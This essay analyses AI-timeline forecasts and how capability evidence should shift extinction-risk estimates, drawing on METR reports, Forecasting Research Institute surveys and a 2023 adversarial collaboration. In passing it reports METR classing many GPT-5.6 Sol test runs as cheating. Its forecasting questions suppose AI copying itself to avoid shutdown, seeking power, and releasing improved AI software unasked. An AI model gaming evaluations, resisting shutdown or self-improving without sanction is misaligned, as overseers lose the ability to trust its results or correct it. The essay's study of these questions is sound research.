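METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) changed the forecasters' minds. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as it historically had, and would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. The main public evidence is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several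 ways.

Cotra estimated how much AI would have to help researchers to double the growth rate of effective compute. Suppose hardware and software used to contribute equally to that growth. If hardware keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. Software research also needs compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up in software requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra raises this to roughly tenfold, with wide uncertainty, because new ideas are getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

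In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's report to imply that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, had given this less than a 4% chance. The forecasters tried several methods of estimating when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

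| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic automates | Late 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the existing model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Before the update, Kokotajlo gave an even chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. These forecasts are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development by much.

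The methods agree fairly well, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because most of them depend on data from one company, and some of that data is staff reports of their own productivity. Progress was also behind the same scenario on public benchmarks but ahead of it on estimates of acceleration.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says METR's findings made him much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then speed up until it produces superintelligence. That acceleration depends on whether extra research labour keeps producing progress when compute for experiments is limited. A doubling of progress rules out the view that this limit takes effect immediately, but the limit could still take effect later. METR's findings are therefore stronger evidence about when AI research will be automated than about what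 follows.

### What the expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a large panel of experts and superforecasters about AI. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the tasks that count, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question resolves when more than half of the panel agree that such a system exists.

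The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047. The panel also forecast when an AI model would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours. The median date was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters, and 2037 for the general public.

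In 2022 the superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did, but in 2026 they expected it slightly earlier than the experts. The comparison is rough because the two surveys used different people and definitions. Still, among people who answered the panel's questions in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, and the experts raised theirs by 0.20.

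Both groups dated the eight-hour task much later than the trend implied. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that METR's January 2026 revision put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. At that pace, the horizon would reach eight hours around March 2027. Before the survey closed, METR measured an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes for a new Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, which brought the projected date forward to November 2026. That horizon was already within the range the panel expected for the end of the year. The median expert must have expected the trend to slow sharply or the measurements to stop keeping up.

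The panel's dates for AGI and the AI Futures Project's dates for Top-Expert-Dominating AI are about twenty years apart. Some of the gap comes from definitions, because the panel required a product on sale at a limited price and a majority vote of its members. The panel also answered six months before METR published its findings about Anthropic. The rest of the gap comes from disagreement about how far today's trends will go, which another year of measurements can help resolve.

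### When tests run out

A test stops being useful when the best models can do nearly all of it. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its older set of tasks, because few of those tasks are that long. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by March, and she calls her forecast much too conservative. However, the 95% confidence interval for that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the pace METR had measured. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to Cotra's original forecast, but it comes from a different set of tasks, so it cannot settle whether she was right to change her mind.

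Longer tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, another LessWrong post, estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

A measured time horizon also depends on the scoring rules. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and classed many of its runs as cheating. Counting these runs as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). The two figures are 4.6 doublings apart.

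The trend holds under most changes to the analysis. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's calculations to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in those human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times longer or shorter, but if the error stayed constant, it would move an arrival date by about five months.

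Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons may have come from crossing this range. If so, early growth would be a poor guide to later growth.

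### Work that nobody can check automatically

A computer can verify the results of the tasks in METR's original set, and developers can train models most easily on tasks of this kind. When a model writes a program that passes its tests, training rewards and strengthens whatever produced the program, and this can happen millions of times. No comparable signal exists for choosing a good research direction, which may take years to prove right. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not have sped up where answers are harder to check.

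METR's November report included some open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design an evaluation that METR could use in its own research, and staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. The report had too few tasks of this kind for anyone to fit a reliable trend yet.

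In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) compares METR's chart with data from inside AI companies. At 80% success, he puts the horizon on real research work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and calculates that the chart implies horizons 33 and 41 times longer for the same models. A constant 40-fold error is only 5.3 doublings, or about 19 months at the current pace, so correcting it would move a forecast of 2028 to 2030.

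Naam also argues that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the chart predicts, which would be a more serious problem for the forecast if true. If the growth rates differ, the gap will keep widening and no fixed correction will make the forecast accurate. His evidence covers only four months, and he obtained the METR-style figures by converting scores on Epoch AI's index instead of testing the models directly. Critics have also objected that some of the tasks employees give to AI may be impossible. Better data from the companies could settle this fairly soon, and the answer would bear directly on AI timelines.

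### Slow adoption

Even a model that can do a job may not change how much work gets done. In October 2026 the news site Ars Technica reported on research into AI coding agents, which write and run programs on their own. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), the agents increased the amount of code teams wrote but not the amount of software they finished, because people could not review the code fast enough.

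Slow adoption would delay the panel's AGI date, which requires a commercial product, more than it delays arrival. Arrival requires only that capable AI exists, and it can exist in a laboratory long before most companies use it. Slow adoption also affects the feedback loop in the AI Futures Project's model, where faster coding has to become faster research. If reviewers hold up code inside AI companies as well, AI systems' time horizons could keep doubling while research speeds up only slightly. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled suggests that at least one company has found a way around this bottleneck, though the public evidence does not show how.

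## How far can a confirmed capability forecast move an extinction estimate?

Suppose the most aggressive forecasts come true and, in 2027, AI systems overtake the best human researchers at a leading company. Someone who had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% would have two reasons to change that figure. The direct reason is that powerful AI would be almost certain to arrive, so any disaster that depends on its arrival would become more probable. The indirect reason is that the people who had forecast the result would deserve more trust about AI, perhaps including their views on extinction. Simple arithmetic limits how far either reason can move the estimate.

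### The direct route

Call the new evidence E. It might be a benchmark score, a time horizon or a year's growth in training compute. For someone who has learned E, the three-factor formula becomes

P(X|E) = P(A|E) × P(M|A,E) × P(C|A,M,E)

If E bears only on arrival, the misalignment and catastrophe factors keep their old values, and dividing the new formula by the old one cancels them:

P(X|E) / P(X) = P(A|E) / P(A)

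The catastrophe estimate rises or falls in exact proportion to the arrival estimate. Since no probability exceeds 1, a confirmed capability forecast can multiply the catastrophe estimate by at most 1/P(A), where P(A) is the probability a person gave to arrival before the confirmation. For someone who already thought arrival 90% likely, that limit is about 1.11.

The two camps in the 2023 study are in this position, since both put the chance of powerful AI arriving by 2100 at about 90%. The table starts from their median estimates, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports them, and shows how each camp's extinction estimate would change if both became certain that powerful AI will arrive, or if both cut its chance to 30%.

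| Arrival by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast (90% and 88%) | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 | 167 |
| Certain | 0.133% | 22.7% | 22.6 | 170 |
| 30% for both | 0.04% | 6.8% | 6.8 | 170 |

Evidence of faster capability progress widens the gap between the two camps' extinction estimates in percentage points, because the same proportional increase adds more to a large number than to a small one. Evidence of slower progress narrows the gap. The ratio between the estimates hardly changes in either case, because both camps multiply by nearly the same amount. Percentage points matter more to a government weighing the costs and benefits of a safety rule, and a fall from 20% to 6.8% would be a large change. The ratio, which stays at about 170, matters more for judging which camp understands the danger better.

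Real results rarely produce certainty. The strength of evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a surprising benchmark score is four times as probable if powerful AI arrives this century as it is if not. That score multiplies the skeptics' odds on arrival by four, which raises their probability of arrival from 90% to about 97% and their catastrophe estimate from 0.12% to 0.13%. The concerned participants' catastrophe estimate rises from 20% to 22%. Lowering either camp's probability of arrival to 30% would take evidence about twenty times as probable if powerful AI never arrives this century as if it does. A year or two of flat scores would be much weaker evidence than that, since more than seventy years would remain for progress to resume.

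The limit allows a large change for people who doubt that powerful AI will arrive. Ben, in the earlier example, gave arrival a 20% chance and catastrophe about a 16% chance. If he became certain of arrival, his estimate of catastrophe would rise to 81%. Anna, who gave arrival an 80% chance, would move only from 2% to 2.5%. Ben's estimate would go from about eight times hers to about 32 times hers. Capability results can therefore change some people's estimates a lot, but they would widen the gap between Ben and Anna, because Ben's greater doubt about arrival was the only factor narrowing it.

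### How forecasters' own estimates respond

The direct route assumes that E carries no information about misalignment or catastrophe. Some forecasters have recorded how their estimates would change if AI advanced quickly, and their answers help test that assumption.

After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence existed by 2070. They defined it as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the economy just as deeply. They also asked about "transformative AI", defined by a year in which world output exceeds that of every earlier year by more than 15%. The Forecasting Research Institute compared these answers with the ones participants gave in the tournament.

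| Extinction from AI by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without any condition | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| If artificial general intelligence exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| If transformative AI exists by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |

Superforecasters more than quadrupled their extinction estimate. If the condition raised it only by making the arrival of general AI by 2070 certain, the formula implies that they had given that arrival a chance of at most 22.5%, and the experts' answers imply at most a third. The superforecasters' figure seems low given their median date of 2060 for "advanced AI", but that was a different and probably easier milestone. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that feeding the superforecasters' forecasts into Ajeya Cotra's model of AI progress gave a median date of about 2090 for transformative AI, against Cotra's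 own 2040. A 22.5% chance by 2070 is roughly consistent with that date.

In the tournament's conditional forecasts, the ratio between the experts' and superforecasters' medians fell from about nine to six for general AI and three for transformative AI. This is the tournament's best evidence that differing views on AI's arrival contributed to the disagreement, but it is fragile. Only 23 experts answered the conditional questions, and their median halved when the wording changed from general to transformative AI, while the superforecasters' stayed the same. The tournament also defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, whereas the later survey gave no definition.

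As a larger check, the 2026 expert panel forecast the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, both overall and if progress up to 2030 is rapid, meaning AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The overall figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| AI catastrophe, median expert | In general | If progress to 2030 is rapid | Factor |
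|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.3% | 1% | 3.3 |
| By 2050 | 2% | 5% | 2.5 |
| By 2100 | 5% | 10% | 2 |

The factor is larger for nearer dates, as expected from the limit of 1/P(A). Few experts are sure that very capable AI will exist by 2030, so learning that it will would change a 2030 estimate a lot. Most already expect it by 2100, so confirmation would change a 2100 estimate less.

But a factor of two for 2100 is larger than the direct route seems to allow. A few weeks earlier, the panel's median expert had given artificial general intelligence an 80% chance before 2100, which would limit the increase to a factor of 1.25 and the estimate to about 6%. Part of the excess may come from definitions, because the rapid scenario includes physical work and the earlier question did not. Another part probably comes from speed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, both optimists and pessimists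 wrote that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. So for these experts, E was also evidence about catastrophe. Even so, a doubling is small beside a 167-fold gap between camps, at 0.3 out of 2.2 on the logarithmic scale.

A third set of answers comes from the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which the institute launched in September 2026 and which takes the median of risk forecasts from four leading AI models. It asks each model to forecast the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months ahead, then to forecast the risk assuming the score lands at the 75th percentile of the model's own range. That assumption raised the forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42, which would take the ensemble's 0.47% to about 0.67%. The four models' forecasts of catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, so assuming a strong benchmark result moved the models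 much less than they differed from one another.

These machine forecasts deserve some caution. The blogger Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But they did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier on conditional questions, which ask how probable one event is if another happens. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on such questions.

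### The indirect route

Suppose an observer doesn't know whether to believe the tournament's experts or its superforecasters about extinction, and so weights them equally. Averaging the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% gives an estimate of 1.69%. Four AI results then come in, and the experts had given each a higher probability than the superforecasters had. How much should the observer change the weights?

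Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio for each result: 2.30 for the MATH benchmark, 3.47 for MMLU, 2.16 for QuALITY and 3.74 for the mathematical olympiad. If the four results were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be the product, about 65. Odds of 65 to 1 would put more than 98% of the weight on the experts and take the pooled estimate to 2.96%, almost the experts' own figure.

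The four results were not independent. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives the combination one chance in 32,000, which probably none of them believed. All four happened largely because language models improved faster than almost everyone expected. If the least likely result, the olympiad medal, never came without the other three, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the medal, and the likelihood ratio would be 8.6% divided by 2.3%, or 3.74. A combined factor between 2 and 4 is more realistic than 65.

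The observer also has to decide whether accuracy about benchmarks says anything about accuracy on extinction. Call the chance that it does the *transfer probability*, *t*. If accuracy transfers, a likelihood ratio *r* takes the experts' weight from one half to r/(r + 1). If it does not, the weight stays at one half. The new weight is the average of the two cases:

experts' weight = t × r/(r + 1) + (1 − t) × ½

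With a transfer probability of 20% and a factor of 4, the experts' weight is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 50%, or 56%. This raises the pooled extinction estimate from 1.69% to 1.85%. The table gives the pooled estimate for other values of the two inputs.

| Likelihood ratio | Transfer 20% | Transfer 50% | Transfer 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.78% | 1.91% | 2.13% |
| 4 | 1.85% | 2.08% | 2.48% |
| 65 | 1.94% | 2.33% | 2.96% |

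The 20% transfer probability is an illustration, since nobody has measured it. In the table, it matters more than the strength of the evidence. At 20%, even overwhelming proof that the experts are better at forecasting benchmarks cannot lift their weight above 60% or the pooled estimate above 1.95%. Starting weights make less difference. An observer who began with 90% of the weight on the superforecasters, because of their long record in other fields, would raise the pooled estimate from 0.64% to 0.75%.

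Future results could also update the estimate. One tournament question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. An affirmation would favour the experts by nine to one and, on its own, with the same transfer probability and equal starting weights, would raise the pooled estimate from 1.69% to 1.90%. If Bostrom does not affirm this by 2030, the result would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one and lower the estimate to 1.68%.

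### Does accuracy about AI progress carry over to extinction?

The argument that the superforecasters' benchmark errors bear on their extinction estimates is that they used the same approach for both. They tend to start from the historical record, in which most trends continue slowly and most alarming predictions fail. This made their benchmark forecasts too low and also keeps their extinction forecasts low. If the approach fails for AI questions in general, a low estimate of AI extinction loses some of its support.

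Forecasts have continued to fail since the tournament. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Alexander calls AI a forecasting anomaly, a field in which methods that work elsewhere seem to fail. One of his examples is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year. He adds that some experts do not accept that there is an anomaly.

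Among the groups Todd scored, only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. If accuracy about AI progress carried over completely to extinction, their opinions on extinction would count for more than anyone else's. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, an estimate of 25% for extinction within the next few decades. But company leaders have an advantage in forecasting AI progress because they see unreleased models and decide how much to spend on the next ones. This inside knowledge is little help in judging whether governments would contain a dangerous system in 2060.

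The main argument against trusting an extinction estimate more because the forecaster was right about capabilities is that the two forecasts require different skills. Forecasting a MATH score requires a sense of how performance grows with computing power, while forecasting extinction requires judgments about what goals AI will acquire, how people will respond, and whether anything could kill everyone.

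The superforecasters' skill at predicting elections and prices did not carry over to benchmark scores, which supports this argument. Election and benchmark questions are both about measurable events a year or two away, so going from one to the other is a smaller step than going from benchmarks to extinction. Anyone who cites the superforecasters' failure as a reason to trust the experts on extinction is assuming that forecasting skill carries over from one subject to another, but that failure is evidence against the assumption. Similarly, the AI forecasters were less skilled on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

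The same evidence can also be counted twice. If the experts and superforecasters differ about AI because the experts expect faster progress, the benchmark results support the experts' timelines, and an observer who follows the direct route has already raised the catastrophe estimate for that reason. Raising it again because the experts have earned trust is justified only if they are also likely to be right about misalignment and catastrophe. Many people's beliefs about speed and danger are linked, but an error about speed does not make the accompanying belief about danger false.

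In the tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with estimates of risk. Listening only to the most accurate participants would therefore leave the pooled estimate about where it was, even if accuracy on those questions carried over to extinction forecasts. Nobody can yet tell whether it does, because the right extinction estimate is unknown. The calculation above shifts weight toward the experts only because it counts the AI questions and ignores those on hydrogen, weapons and disease. That choice is defensible, since AI is the subject, but it leaves little more than a single observation as evidence.

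Judging forecasters by a different track record would lower the estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute looked separately at the fifth of each group with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' answers. These top superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top experts put it at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all experts. Averaging the two top groups' estimates gives 0.16%, about a tenth of the original pooled estimate.

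That change is far larger than any the benchmark results produce, and it rests on 16 superforecasters and five experts. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small social group whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together. The institute cites evidence that this skill correlates with short-range accuracy, but whether it correlates with long-range accuracy is unknown. Anyone who takes the indirect route must therefore choose which track record to give more weight, and that choice determines whether the estimate rises or falls.

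The remaining tournament questions, many of which resolve in 2030, may help. The institute plans to check whether the forecasters who do best over five to eight years hold different views on long-term risk. A clear correlation would strengthen the indirect route, but it still would not show whether those views were correct.

### Did the gap shrink as timelines converged?

If disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive explained much of the disagreement about risk, experts and superforecasters should have moved closer on risk as their dates converged. Their dates for advanced AI were 14 years apart in 2022, and that gap had nearly closed by spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040. Experts gave a 35% chance that it would be comparable to electricity, 24% to agriculture and 11% to the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave 34%, 23%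 and 8.5%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which reports an earlier survey in the same series, found that the groups forecast similar progress on most questions and that experts expected more where they differed.

The risk estimates are harder to compare. The most useful question is how likely AI is to kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, because the institute asked it in similar words in 2022 and 2026.

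| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters, 2022 | Experts, 2022 | Experts, 2026 | Four AI models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| By 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| By 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5% | 12.3% |

The experts' estimate for 2100 fell by more than half between 2022 and 2026, although AI advanced faster than the 2022 experts had expected. The fall may reflect who answered rather than a change of mind, because the two groups were made up of different people. About 30 AI specialists answered the question in the 2022 tournament, whose experts had often come through the effective altruism movement. The 2026 panel also includes industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. A change of mind would contradict the direct route, on which evidence of faster AI progress can only raise the estimate.

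The institute also asked superforecasters the question in 2026, but its summary of the survey reports only the experts' median. If the superforecasters' median were still 2.13%, the ratio between the groups would have fallen from 5.6 to 2.3, entirely because the experts' median fell. Without the superforecasters' 2026 median, it is impossible to tell whether the gap has changed.

The direct route gives a prediction for the missing number. In 2022 the superforecasters' answers implied at most a 22.5% chance of general AI by 2070. In 2026 they gave it an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it arrived at all, a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. Together these imply a 40% chance by 2047, and so at least 40% by 2070. Their risk estimate should then have risen at least 1.8-fold, to nearly 4%. This prediction is loose because the definitions and the people changed between the surveys. A 2026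 figure close to 2% would suggest that late timelines were never what kept the superforecasters' estimates low, while a figure of 4% or more would suggest that they were a real part of the reason.

The groups agree closely on the questions for which both medians exist. Each gives a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Each also gives a 50% chance that an AI disaster that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion will happen by 2035, assuming one happens by 2050. These answers are of little help in estimating the risk of extinction, because someone could expect both a deadly accident and a strict government response to it, and still think the response would prevent anything worse.

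One person's estimate at one time cannot show whether the concerned as a group have changed their estimates. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Harford (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Harford suspects that many such numbers are made up, but even if Hubinger's is carefully considered, it has this limitation.

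A better test would be to ask the same people the catastrophe question twice. This would show whether those who brought their timelines forward also raised their estimates of the risk, and by how much. The institute has already surveyed the same people twice about AI's impact, with 264 experts and superforecasters answering in both summer 2025 and spring 2026.

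## Which near-term results did skeptics and concerned forecasters say would change their minds?

The arithmetic so far assumes that a capability result affects only the probability of arrival, but people may not reason that way. In the 2023 study, the 22 participants looked for events that could happen by 2030 and forecast how each would change their own estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100.

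Rosenberg and colleagues ran the study in April and May 2023 as an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended many of them.

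Over eight weeks, the median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which they had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. By the end, both sides could state the opposing arguments well, but their estimates had barely converged from the starting medians of 0.10% for skeptics and 25% for concerned participants.

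Participants and organisers proposed about 250 candidate cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 forecasting questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. Participants spent about an hour on each of four questions, three of which were more carefully worded versions of quick questions. For every question, participants estimated the probability of the event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened. The organisers then calculated each person's implied probability of catastrophe if it did not happen. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published a version of the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

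### Two measures of a good question

The study's first measure, *value of information*, is how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their own estimate. Write Q for the near-term event and X for the catastrophe:

value of information = P(Q) × D(P(X|Q), P(X)) + P(not Q) × D(P(X|not Q), P(X))

D(p, q) is p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). It measures how much a forecaster can expect their score to improve when they replace an old estimate q with a better-informed estimate p.

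Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. If AI does learn this, their estimate of catastrophe rises to 28%, and if not, it falls to 15.7%. With base-10 logarithms, the question's value of information is 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217, so the question provides about 2% of the maximum, which is good by the study's standards.

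The second measure, *value of discrimination*, is how much the answer is expected to shrink the gap between two people's estimates. The study's gap works out to the difference between the estimates multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of their odds. For example, the gap is 1.28 between a pessimist who thinks artificial general intelligence is 99% likely and catastrophe 60% likely, and an optimist who puts both at 1%. Both agree that if such AI arrives, catastrophe is 60% likely, so its arrival would reduce the gap to zero. If it does not arrive, the optimist's estimate of catastrophe falls to 0.4%, the pessimist's stays at 60%, and the gap grows to 1.53.

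To average the two outcomes, the study combines the two people's probabilities for the event using the geometric mean of their odds, which here gives 50%. The expected gap is then 0.77, so the question has removed 40% of the disagreement. A capability proxy would do the same if the camps agreed about the danger of powerful AI and disagreed only about whether it was coming.

Under this measure, a question can be expected to bring two people closer together only if they disagree about how likely the event is, which explains many of the results. Consistent forecasters cannot expect their own estimate to rise or fall on average, because today's estimate is already the average of the estimates they might hold later. So if two people agree on how likely the event is, their expected future gap is at least as large as their present one.

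### Capability questions

The table gives median answers to the main capability questions. "Share of maximum" is the value of information as a percentage of the crystal ball's value, with the skeptics' figure first. The last column is the expected change in the gap for the median pair among the 121 possible pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, skeptics | Chance, concerned | Share of maximum | Gap |
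|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 70% | 65% | 0%, 0.48% | widens 1.01% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematics problems | 20% | 10% | 0%, 0.29% | widens 1.64% |
| A robot assembles a complicated model car from written instructions | 5% | 20% | 0%, 0.46% | narrows 2.81% |
| The compute needed for a top benchmark score falls a hundredfold in a month | 2% | 15% | 0%, 0.06% | narrows 1.43% |
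| AI writes and releases better AI-writing software, unasked | 2% | 10% | 0.03%, 0.40% | narrows 1.58% |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 19% | 33% | 0%, 0.20% | narrows 0.74% |

Results in coding and mathematics, the two abilities that benchmarks track most closely, would not have changed the median skeptic's estimate of catastrophe, which was 0.12% whether or not AI learned to write long programs reliably. The median concerned participant's estimate was 25% if it did and 16% if it did not, but most concerned participants already expected it to. Both groups also gave this almost the same probability, so the result was unlikely to reduce their disagreement.

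The questions that narrowed the gap were about events that concerned forecasters thought much more likely than skeptics did. One example is the hundredfold efficiency gain, which both camps took as a sign that AI had begun to improve itself. It would have raised the median concerned forecaster's estimate from about 23% to 32% and the median skeptic's from 0.10% to 0.30%. Its expected effect is small mainly because neither camp thought it would happen.

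The question of whether the American economy would grow by an average of 4% a year until 2030 had no value of information for the median person in either camp. Many participants did not see a clear link between growth and AI risk, and some pointed out that growth had exceeded 4% in the late 1990s without AI contributing.

The questions had little expected effect on skeptics partly because their starting probabilities were so low. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%. The share of maximum corrects for this by comparing a question's value with the value of knowing the outcome for certain, which is also small for someone who is already nearly certain. On that measure, each skeptic's most informative question had a median value of 9.5%, compared with 5.3% for concerned forecasters. Skeptics did have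 cruxes, but these differed from person to person and were rarely about coding or mathematics.

### Alignment questions

If the camps disagree mainly about misalignment, questions about alignment research should be more informative than questions about capabilities. The next table gives median estimates of the chance of catastrophe for some of these questions, and for two others relevant to the catastrophe factor.

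| Event by 2030 | Skeptics, if yes / if no | Concerned, if yes / if no | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts agree on a solution to alignment in principle | 0.10% / 0.10% | 2% / 23.8% | widens 1.95% |
| Three of five leading alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 0.10% / 0.10% | 6% / 32.4% | widens 10.33% |
| A language model that can never describe violence, with theory to explain why | 0.10% / 0.10% | 8% / 23.8% | widens 1.31% |
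| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 0.20% / 0.12% | 30% / 17.8% | narrows 2.01% |
| Superforecasters think technology able to kill everyone is over 90% likely by 2100 | 0.75% / 0.19% | 25% / 25% | no change |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 0.20% / 0.12% | 40% / 18.9% | narrows 2.11% |

An agreed solution to alignment would lower the median concerned participant's forecast from 25% to 2% and leave the median skeptic's unchanged. No capability result had nearly as large an effect. If the solution affects only misalignment among the three factors, and not arrival or catastrophe, the concerned group expects it to cut the chance of misalignment by a factor of about 12.

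The skeptics' answer has several possible explanations. Some already expected people to solve alignment, so a solution would only confirm what they believed. Many distrusted theoretical arguments about AI and may have distrusted a theoretical solution as well. The question's wording also left the verdict to a panel chosen by the concerned team, and the skeptics had little reason to accept the panel's judgment.

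Both camps gave the solution a 5% chance. Finding one would sharply shrink the gap between them. But a consistent forecaster whose estimate would fall if a solution were found must raise it slightly if none is, so the concerned would probably move a little further from the skeptics. The medians in the table do not show this rise, because medians need not average out as one person's forecasts do. The expected gap widens because the small, likely increase slightly outweighs the large, unlikely decrease.

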